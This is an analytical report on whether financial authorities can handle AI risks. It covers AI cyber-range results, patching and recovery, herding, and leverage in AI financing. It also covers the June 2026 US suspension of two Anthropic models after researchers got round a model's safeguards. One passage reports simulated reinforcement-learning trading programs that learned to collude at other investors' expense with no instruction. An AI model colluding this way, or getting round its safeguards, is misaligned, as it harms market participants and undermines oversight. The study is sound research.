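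The Last Ones is a small range with weak defences, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI published the results on Zero Energy on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

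| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Models from late 2025 | 34% of steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs |

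A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than an attack on a well-defended bank. Safeguards were disabled, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. One standard Windows protection was also off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest fixes. The network did run automatic protection software.

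In other ways, a real bank could be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no real users and none of the old systems that many banks still run. AISI also noted that a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. The test is therefore strong evidence that good network design alone no longer stops the best models, but much weaker evidence about a bank whose staff spot intruders and shut them out within minutes.

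OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", a level that covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. AISI said its results support that rating. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Its success rate in each of the first three groups was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol or better.

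Safeguards make the public versions of these models less useful to criminals, but criminals can download open models and run them without safeguards. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. A test run of fixed length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the same delay applied to Zero Energy, criminals could have comparable tools by mid-2027. AISI cautions that the past delay does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that closed models made in 2026.

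### How one flaw becomes a systemic event

Most cyberattacks on finance have had only local effects. One bank loses a service for a while, but its customers and competitors carry on. The ESRB points out that this stability depends on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping.

Shared software makes overlap more likely, because one flaw exposes every bank that uses the product. A flaw in a payment system could be worse, because banks may have no other system to use. British regulators can now inspect the four cloud suppliers that the Treasury designated in July 2026, and EU rules make most financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers. But the ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including the volunteers who maintain free software components.

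Banks have also relied on having time to fix flaws in their software before attackers can use them. Someone who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker in private, and the maker often has up to 90 days to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. After that, attackers used to need weeks to build a working attack. The ESRB says that AI can cut those weeks to hours, partly because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Attackers may therefore be able to exploit a flaw before firms have installed the fix.

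A simple model shows how much the shorter time matters. Suppose a bank installs fixes every T days, makers release fixes evenly over that period, and attackers need a days to exploit a newly published flaw. If a is less than T, the bank is open to attack for an average of:

(T − a)² / 2T days per flaw

A bank that installs fixes every 30 days is exposed for an average of 1.35 days if attackers need 21 days. If attackers need only half a day, its average exposure rises to 14.5 days. To get back to 1.35 days, the bank would have to install fixes about twice a week.

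That leaves less time for testing, and a bad fix can stop a service as completely as an attack can, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Suppose the bank installed 30 fixes a month, each with a 0.2% chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage that month would be about 6%. If the number of fixes doubled and hasty testing raised the risk of each to 1%, that chance would rise to about 45%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a bank cannot simply speed up its current routine.

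The number of fixes is already rising sharply. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Banks usually assess each serious flaw separately and deal with the most dangerous first. The ESRB expects serious flaws to become too numerous for this process to handle. An attacker may also be able to combine minor flaws that a bank has put off fixing.

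Authorities could make the trade-off easier by allowing more planned downtime. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, an industry group, which argues that a bank is behaving responsibly when it briefly closes a service to install an urgent fix, and that authorities should not treat the closure as a failure. Closing mobile banking for a few hours with notice would often be better than losing it for a week without warning.

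A cyberattack can become a financial crisis through loss of confidence. Customers cannot easily tell whether their bank is safe, so repeated short outages may lead them to move their money. In the mildest of the ESRB's three scenarios, attacks on small banks and crypto firms never stop the wider system, but savers still move deposits to larger banks. A small bank could then run short of cash even after restoring all its computers.

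Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, gave a similar warning in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026. He wrote that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence across whole markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The FSB (2026) summary of the letter also mentions fragile government debt markets, weaknesses in private credit and high asset prices. An attack that calm markets would absorb could do much more damage if investors were already nervous.

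### The ESRB's most severe scenario

The ESRB presents its three scenarios as illustrations and does not say how likely they are. In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a working copy of a frontier model.

1. Intelligence agencies learn that the model may soon leak more widely. They wrongly expect the state to use it mainly against defence companies, energy and water.
2. The state instead gains hidden access to the companies that run payments, clearing and settlement (the last two being the steps that complete a trade). It also prepares a disinformation campaign.
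3. Some of these companies notice the cruder break-in attempts but miss the better ones. They have no EU-wide system for sharing the warning signs, and EU institutions have no comparable model to defend themselves with.
4. The state realises that it can no longer hide its use of the model, so it attacks early and hits several companies at once. Their backup arrangements cannot cope, and the disinformation adds to public alarm.
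5. The state leaks the model to criminals and activists, whose own attacks spread the disruption and cause lasting damage to the financial sector.

Known defences could help a lot at the second and third stages. Quicker fixes would close some of the ways in, and better monitoring would catch more intruders. But one company's monitoring protects others only if the company can warn them quickly. By the fourth stage, prevention has failed, and the outcome depends on whether payments can continue without the damaged systems.

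The scenario also depends on several things going wrong together, and authorities can change some of them. Hong Kong and Singapore have set up public-private task forces to share information about AI-enabled threats. Europe will find it harder to secure access to defensive models, because a foreign government can withdraw it, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. The scenario is therefore more useful for identifying weaknesses to fix than for predicting what will happen.

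### How far known defences go

Attacks recorded so far mostly support Crisanto and colleagues, who report that weak login security and known but unfixed flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attackers' tools were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might not be.

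Defenders benefit from AI too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

But the NCSC's finding concerned attacks that use widely available tools, including cheap open models, and it may not hold for models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI's progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

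Firms also often fail to use the defences they have. For example, they fixed only a small share of critical flaws in 2025. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that over 99% of the flaws it found had not yet been fixed. An FCA review of several firms found that the pace of discovering flaws was growing faster than firms' ability to respond.

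AI can speed up defence, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something in the target's network, but a bank that lets an agent change its payment system without checks could cause the kind of outage it was trying to prevent.

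British authorities have so far relied on known defences. In a joint statement on 15 May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to fix flaws faster and on a larger scale, using automation where appropriate, and to account for the added risk from software its makers no longer support. They also told firms to manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, and to consider AI-enabled defences and insurance.

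The statement added that it was not meant to introduce new expectations. Its advice is sensible and would make a bank that followed it much harder to attack. But it set no deadlines for fixing flaws, and it mostly addressed what each firm should do by itself, which helps less when the weakness is in a supplier they share.

The ESRB's position is closer to Crisanto and colleagues' than it first appears. Finance did not meet the standard of "fully effective" before AI either. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and it does not say that banks lack a particular technology. It mainly wants AI companies, software makers, banks and authorities to coordinate. Crisanto and colleagues also want better maps of shared suppliers, joint tests with those suppliers, and faster information sharing.

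The evidence supports individual banks using known defences faster. This will probably not be enough to protect the financial system as a whole, because a bank cannot fix its supplier's software or keep a national payment system running on its own. The financial system most clearly lacks a dependable way to provide basic services when nobody can trust the main systems.

### Keeping payments going after a successful attack

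Other banks could take over a failed bank's basic functions. After Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid in late 2022, the country's central bank organised Power Banking, a joint network of branches with backup power, spare communication links and extra cash. Customers of one bank can withdraw money from another's cash machines. Power Banking shows that competing banks can cover for one another in an emergency, at least for simple services such as cash withdrawals.

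Unlike most power cuts, a cyberattack can destroy or corrupt a bank's records, in which case another bank won't know how much each customer has. That other bank could pay everyone a small fixed amount and settle the differences later, but paying more would require a recent copy of the accounts.

American banks began preparing such copies in 2015 through an industry programme called Sheltered Harbor. Member banks store their customers' account data each night in a common format, in a vault separate from their own networks. The copy can be up to a day old, so the bank still has to work out which payments are missing from it. If attackers have been quietly altering records for weeks, the latest copies will contain those changes too, so a bank also needs older copies and a way to find the most recent one it can trust.

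A separate back-up system can also process new payments. It gives the best protection if it runs different software under a different operator, because a standby built on the same software has the same flaws. In 2014 the Bank of England adopted such a standby, run by the financial messaging network Swift, for its main large-payment system. When the main system failed for about nine hours that October, staff repaired it instead of switching over. That may have been the right decision, but it meant the outage did not test the standby.

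The slowest option is to rebuild from bare hardware, which means wiping every machine and reinstalling software from copies known to be clean. In 2017, malware called NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It could restore its network partly because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before the malware arrived, which saved a vital copy of the network's records. A bank should not have to rely on such luck. Before reconnecting, it also has to fix the flaw that let the attackers in, or they could use it again.

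These options work best together. Other banks could use the stored copy of the accounts to handle cash and urgent payments in the first hours, while the failed bank rebuilt its systems over the following days. The plan is much less realistic if several large banks fail at once, because the remaining banks may not have enough staff, cash or computing capacity to take over.

A bank that has rebuilt its systems also has to persuade other firms that it is safe to reconnect. When ransomware hit the American brokerage of China's largest bank, ICBC, in November 2023, other firms cut their links with it. The brokerage sent the details of some trades by courier on a USB stick, and its parent put in money to cover what the brokerage temporarily owed. If banks agree beforehand on what evidence of safety they will accept, they can reconnect sooner.

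### The exercise that would settle the question

The best published evidence on how banks recover from cyberattacks predates the AI models that now worry authorities. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested 109 banks on a scenario in which an attack got past every defence and severely disrupted the databases behind their core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire, and 28 also carried out a real recovery test. The central bank found that banks had response and recovery plans but still needed to improve in areas including meeting their own recovery targets and assessing their dependence on outside suppliers.

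The test was valuable because it assumed that prevention had failed and made some banks demonstrate a recovery. But it mainly assessed each bank's own ability to recover, so a bank could do well and still be unable to cope if its payment system, its cloud supplier and several of its competitors failed at the same time. Hong Kong's central bank is working with banks on a new way to test response and recovery.

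An exercise that settled the question would bring together several large banks, a payment system and a supplier they all use. The organisers would copy the participants' real networks, including their cloud services and older software, and have security staff and defensive AI working as usual. An independent team would then attack several participants at once with the best AI models available. The banks would use only known defences, deploying them as fast as they could sustain, and the organisers would count outages caused by rushed fixes as failures.

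If essential payments still went through by the end of each day, at normal volume and with no more outages than usual, Crisanto and colleagues would be right that known defences are enough when firms use them quickly. If banks that had installed every available fix still lost essential services at the same time, and could restore them quickly enough only by switching to separate systems, the ESRB would be right that finance lacks an adequate framework. If only banks with overdue fixes failed, the main problem would be enforcement, which supervisors could begin to address with their existing powers.

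Authorities would have to repeat the exercise often. AISI estimated in spring 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling about every 4.7 months, so a year after passing, banks could face models that can complete tasks almost six times as long.

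## Whether financial authorities can see and contain market shocks caused by AI

AI could set off a financial crisis without a cyberattack or technical failure. Trading agents might all sell at once, lenders might lose confidence in the companies building data centres, or rapid economic change might leave borrowers unable to repay loans that banks made on the expectation of steady wages. Supervisors would need different data to detect each of these shocks and different tools to contain it. For instance, a trading halt can interrupt a sell-off by trading agents, but it doesn't help borrowers pay their mortgages.

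### AI agents that trade alike

Herding is when many traders or AI agents make the same move at once. People herd too, but a thousand people will usually react to the same news in more varied ways than a thousand copies of one model with similar instructions.

A simple calculation shows why disagreement matters. Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 2%, and every 1% fall prompts sales that lower prices by another k%. The total fall is then:

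2% / (1 − k)

If some agents buy what others sell, k might be 0.2, and prices fall by 2.5%. If most agents react the same way and k is 0.8, prices fall by 10%. If k reaches 1, selling causes more selling until other buyers step in or someone halts trading.

Computer-driven funds crowded into the same trades before modern AI. In August 2007, forced sales by one or more large funds caused losses at otherwise unconnected funds that held similar shares. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe a newer sign of crowding in a strategy that uses language models to turn news articles into trading signals. Its risk-adjusted returns fell by roughly half from their peak after such models became widely available in 2018, probably because more investors were trading on the same signals. But the decline may also mean that prices now reflect news faster,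 which is good for a market in normal times.

Laboratory evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave models a classic task in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own hints more than people do, so they herded less. They herded more when the researchers told them to maximise profit and following the crowd was the rational choice. The experiment does not test the main worry about shared models, because each trader had a separate hint. Agents that use the same model to read the same news may have no independent information to rely on.

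The Bank of England's work on AI risks will focus on herding that could deepen a market sell-off, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, as BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains. The researchers plan to compare these agents with traders that follow simple fixed rules, and to find out what makes the agents act alike. They will then put the market under stress and try ways of changing the agents' behaviour, according to a summary of *Project Logos*. The project was still at the launch stage in June 2026 and had no findings.

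Aldridge and Krawciw offer a much simpler illustration with two simulated agents. Each agent's return is:

r = μ + βF + √(1 − β²) ε

Here F is a signal that both agents use, ε is luck that affects only one agent, μ is the average return and β is how heavily each agent relies on the shared signal. When conditions go from calm to stressed, the chance that both agents lose money at once rises from 39.2% to 79.3%, and the correlation between their returns rises from 0.21 to 0.81.

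Aldridge and Krawciw chose these percentages as targets and then solved for the values of μ and β that would produce them. They also assumed that each agent's own chance of a loss rises from 60% to 85%. Under that assumption, two unrelated agents would both lose 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so most of the increase comes from worse conditions, and crowding adds only about seven points. The model still shows that no firm can measure β from its own records, because β depends on what other firms are doing.

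### Collusion that nobody ordered

Trading programs can also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense, as Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several programs are given an asset's true value and choose how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, which partly hides the programs' orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total. A larger order earns more at any given price, but it also moves the price towards the true value, which reduces every program's profit. Programs that compete should therefore trade more heavily than programs that collude.

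The programs used reinforcement learning, keeping a running score of how profitable each action had been. They learned to act less aggressively and earned more than they should have if they were competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

When there was little random trading, the programs did this by monitoring the price. If it moved further than light trading could explain, they traded heavily for a while, which punished any program that had traded more than the others. When there was a lot of random trading, the price could no longer reveal heavy trading by one program, but the programs still traded lightly because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns $10 on average but can lose $90, while a small order reliably earns $6. A program that tries the large order and loses money gives it a low score and stops using it, so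 the score is never corrected. If every program does this, they all place small orders, as a cartel would.

Collusion of this kind makes prices less informative and markets less liquid, so it is harder to trade without moving the price. It does not cause a crash by itself, but a less liquid market falls further when a shock comes. In later simulations by Dou and colleagues, which Aldridge and Krawciw summarise, learning agents sometimes destabilised prices by riding bubbles together. At other times they failed to coordinate, which steadied prices.

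All these programs learned over very many rounds in a market with fixed rules. Real markets change constantly, and agents built on language models learn differently, so the experiments show that this behavior is possible but not how common it will be. They still expose a weakness in enforcement, because investigators usually look for an agreement or a message between traders, and these programs had neither.

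### What circuit breakers can and cannot stop

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. American share markets generally stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day and again if it falls 13%, and they close for the day if it falls 20%. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020.

Trading halts work best when a shock comes from machines reacting to one another. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading paused for just five seconds in the main market for US share-index futures, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. A pause gives people time to find a faulty AI agent and buyers time to arrive.

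A trading halt in one market can disrupt another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds when they could not trade the shares inside them. Investors may also hurry to sell before a halt begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days.

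A halt also leaves the agents unchanged, so they may resume selling if they restart with the same model, instructions and news. Most trading in bonds and currencies takes place outside exchanges, where no single operator can stop it. Lenders can also still demand their money while the share market is closed.

A kill switch stops an individual trader while others keep trading. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Breeden has asked whether authorities need something similar for the whole market, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Using such a switch could backfire if the AI agents it stopped were also doing much of the buying. Authorities would first have to know which agents were selling and who would still be willing to buy once those agents were stopped.

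### The debt behind AI investment

Investors can lose heavily on AI even if AI agents never place a trade. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that large technology companies had paid for most AI infrastructure with their own cash and shares, but that their borrowing was growing fast. By 26 November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

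Circular financing can make demand for AI look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the AI company reports a successful fundraising, but no outside customer has paid for anything. A bank that lends to both may think it has two independent borrowers when both are relying on the same future customers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that such deals make underlying demand hard to gauge.

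Even if the technology succeeds, cheaper AI models could disappoint investors by reducing what AI companies can charge. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also mentions this risk and warns that debt could spread losses beyond the share market. Shareholders expect to bear losses, but a default on bonds or bank loans can force lenders to cut credit to companies unconnected to AI.

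Investors repeatedly revised their expectations of AI companies' earnings between July and November 2026, and the financial system has so far coped. The Bank found that these revisions and other shocks made markets more volatile, but that trouble in one market had spread little to others. The shocks were moderate, though, and the Bank considers it increasingly likely that several weaknesses will cause trouble at the same time.

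### The forced sale at Situational Awareness

The near-collapse of the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2026 shows how borrowing magnifies a fall in AI shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the fund in 2024 to bet on chips, memory and data centres. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a report that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When shares such as SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by about 30%, its banks demanded more collateral (a margin call).

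Such demands grow quickly. In a simplified example, a fund starts with $100 million of its own money and $300 million of loans, and its bank will lend at most 75% of the value of the shares the fund holds.

| Stage | Shares | Loans | Fund's own money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the fall | $400m | $300m | $100m |
| After shares fall 15% | $340m | $300m | $40m |
| After the forced sale | $160m | $120m | $40m |

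A 15% fall wipes out 60% of the fund's own money and forces it to sell more than half of its remaining shares. If the sale lowers prices further, the bank makes another margin call. Rival traders made this worse for Situational Awareness by working out what it owned and betting that it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run.

Before markets opened on 30 July, the trading firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public shares at a discount of more than 10%. The fund repaid its lenders and survived. It was down 67% for the month but up 80% for the year.

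News reports broadly confirm Aldridge and Krawciw's account of the case, though Aldridge and Krawciw write that the fund sold its entire public portfolio and other reports say it sold most of it. The fund's size is also uncertain. Aldridge and Krawciw put its peak at $45 billion, as does Roytburg, but 李, in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, gives a figure of just over $20 billion and cites the Financial Times for a sale of about $16 billion of shares to Citadel. If the fund had borrowed three dollars for every dollar of the $45 billion, it would have held $180 billion of investments, over ten times what it reportedly sold to Citadel. The borrowing ratio therefore probably applied to only part of the fund.

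The Bank of England had seen the general danger, warning on 7 July that leverage (investing with borrowed money) had increased significantly in share markets (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026). But supervisors cannot tell from a market-wide warning which fund is about to fail or which banks have lent to it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later subpoenaed the fund's banks, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026), published on 24 August. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) names them as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The inquiry, which does not imply wrongdoing, came more than three weeks after the sale. Even the SEC's emergency reporting rule, in force since December 2023, gave large hedge fund managers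 up to 72 hours to report extreme losses, while Citadel and the fund agreed their deal in less than 24 hours.

Supervisors can also watch hedge funds through the banks that lend to them. This approach failed in 2021 with the investment firm Archegos. None of its lenders knew how much it had borrowed from the others, and together they lost more than $10 billion. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England stepped up their examination of banks' dealings with big trading firms after losses at Jane Street, one such firm, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*.

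The July sale is weak evidence that authorities can contain a shock, because it ended when a private buyer with enough cash bought the shares. If several similar funds had failed in the same week, there might have been no such buyer. Central banks can lend against government bonds or buy them in an emergency, as the Bank of England did in 2022, but they rarely support the shares of private companies.

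### When growth itself causes losses

A financial crisis usually comes with a recession, but transformative AI could cause large losses during a boom. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish explain part of the reason in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Companies that expect high profits also want to borrow and invest. With less saving and more borrowing, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise. A standard formula for this is:

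r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If they come to expect 10% growth, the real rate rises to 11%.

A rise of that size would hurt anyone holding long-term bonds. An inflation-protected bond that pays £100 in ten years is worth about £74 at a real rate of 3%, but only £35 at 11%. Bondholders would take the loss as soon as expectations changed, which could be years before growth increased. Chow and colleagues add that a serious risk of human extinction would also raise interest rates, because people save less if they think they may not live to spend the money.

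Data from many countries support the link between expected growth and real rates, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If most of AI's gains went to a small group and everyone else feared losing their jobs, workers would save more, which would push rates down. The Bank of England believes AI investment may already be raising real interest rates around the world by increasing the demand for capital. But it attributes the recent rise in British government borrowing costs mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, so the rise does not show that investors expect AI to transform the economy.

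Higher rates would be especially dangerous if wages fell at the same time. Banks base the size of a mortgage largely on the borrower's salary, and they assume that most borrowers will keep earning for decades. The table covers a borrower who earns £50,000 and has a £200,000 mortgage to repay over 25 years. It shows the share of their pre-tax pay that would go on the mortgage if their salary fell by 30%, their interest rate rose from 4% to 9%, or both.

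| Salary | Mortgage rate | Share of pay spent on the mortgage |
|---|---:|---:|
| £50,000 | 4% | 25% |
| £35,000 | 4% | 36% |
| £50,000 | 9% | 40% |
| £35,000 | 9% | 58% |

In an ordinary recession, the central bank cuts interest rates, which helps borrowers whose incomes have fallen. In an AI boom, it might have to keep rates high to prevent inflation even as many workers lost pay. A bank could not rely on its government bonds to offset losses on bad loans, since high rates would have lowered the bonds' value. Some of its other assets, such as loans to profitable AI companies, might do very well, but a local mortgage lender would have few of those.

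### What stress tests leave out

Stress tests estimate how banks would fare in a severe but plausible scenario. The scenario in the Bank of England's 2025 test was closer to the case above than most. In it, British output fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and the Bank's interest rate reached 8%. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee judged the banking system well capitalised.

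That result is reassuring about unemployment combined with high mortgage rates. But in that scenario the economy was shrinking and inflation reached 10%, so real interest rates were low. The main tests run by the Federal Reserve and the European Banking Authority also assume a shrinking economy. None combines fast growth, high real rates and a lasting fall in workers' income. A bank could pass them all and still have lent too much to people whose jobs AI might take.

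Tests of individual banks are also poorly suited to assessing the risk of herding, which comes from how firms respond to one another. The Bank of England ran a better kind of exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms in 2023 and 2024. The firms said what they would do in a market shock, learned how others' actions would change conditions, and then revised their plans. Breeden wants to build on this approach for AI. AI agents could make such exercises more realistic, because a firm can put its actual agent into the simulation instead of asking a manager to guess what the agent would do.

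### What supervisors can see

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* that many of its member authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. They relied heavily on surveys and conversations with firms, and the results were hard to compare because of data gaps and differing definitions of AI. The board suggested indicators for tracking dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets. Surveys can show how many firms use a product, but they are too slow to alert authorities when hundreds of AI agents start selling the same shares.

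Public filings reveal little about how firms control their AI. Aldridge and Krawciw examined SEC filings from 100 of the largest American money managers and found that 75 disclosed some use of AI, but only 24 of those reported a formal policy for governing it. Some of the other 51 may have a policy they did not mention, so the finding is stronger evidence that firms disclose too little than that they control their AI poorly.

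Aldridge and Krawciw also report an informal LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals said they had no working system for governing AI agents. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the true share is probably even higher, because people who answer such polls tend to follow AI closely. But people frustrated by a lack of rules may also be more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure.

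The poll is less useful than their proposal that firms disclose which outside models and news feeds their trading agents depend on. EU transaction reports already identify the algorithm behind a trade, so regulators could add the AI model it runs on. They could then see quickly whether a wave of selling came from one model. Supervisors may also use AI to search these records.

Better records of AI agents would not have helped supervisors detect the summer's biggest AI-related market shock, because people chose the investments at the fund involved, Situational Awareness. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a risk score based on autonomy and frequent retraining would have rated the fund safer than an automated news-trading strategy. To see the danger, supervisors needed to know how much the fund had borrowed, from whom, and which other funds held the same shares.

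### What would show that authorities can contain a shock

A good test would put the trading agents that large firms use into a shared simulation and give them all the same bad news. Supervisors would have to identify any common model behind the selling while the simulated market was still open. They would then halt trading, order any changes they thought necessary, and restart it. If the agents resumed the same sell-off, the halt would have delayed the shock without containing it. The organisers should also test whether switching off the worst agents leaves enough buyers.

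Regulators could run an unannounced drill to test how well they can see leverage. They would pick a large hedge fund and try to work out, within a day, its total borrowing, its lenders and the other funds most exposed to the same shares. The failure of several such funds at once would be a real test. If banks kept lending and government bond markets kept working without emergency support, that would be strong evidence that the authorities can contain a shock. The evidence would be weaker if central banks had to improvise a rescue.

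A stress test for transformative AI would need a new scenario, perhaps with growth of 8% a year, real interest rates four points higher and a 15% fall in total pay that lasts for five years. Banks would report which borrowers could no longer pay and whether gains elsewhere covered the losses. If a bank ran short of capital in the test, supervisors could make it raise more while profits were still good. More capital would protect the bank but would not help households that could no longer afford their homes. Only governments and legislatures can make the tax and welfare decisions needed to help them, so finance ministries would also have to take part in the test.

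## Whether governments can judge and restrict a dangerous AI model

A financial supervisor can halt trading or make a bank raise capital, but it usually has no power over the AI model causing the problem. If the model itself seems dangerous, a government has to decide whether to block all access to it. The United States blocked all access to Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026. This is the best test so far of whether a government can make such a decision well.

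### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide.

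This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's business customers would have struggled to separate users by nationality too. Their internal tools and AI agents may send requests to a model automatically, so they would have had to find every connection and work out who was using it.

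On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do security work it would normally refuse. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis reconstructs the government's side from press reports. Senior officials thought the weakness was serious enough that the model should be taken down. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the process reportedly ended in a 90-minute ultimatum.

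Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said the weakness was narrow because it unlocked one kind of task without defeating the safeguards in general. It also argued that no company can yet build safeguards that nobody will get around, so withdrawing models over findings like this one would stop almost all new releases.

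Anthropic later tested whether the weakness had given anyone an ability they could not get elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still added a safeguard that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

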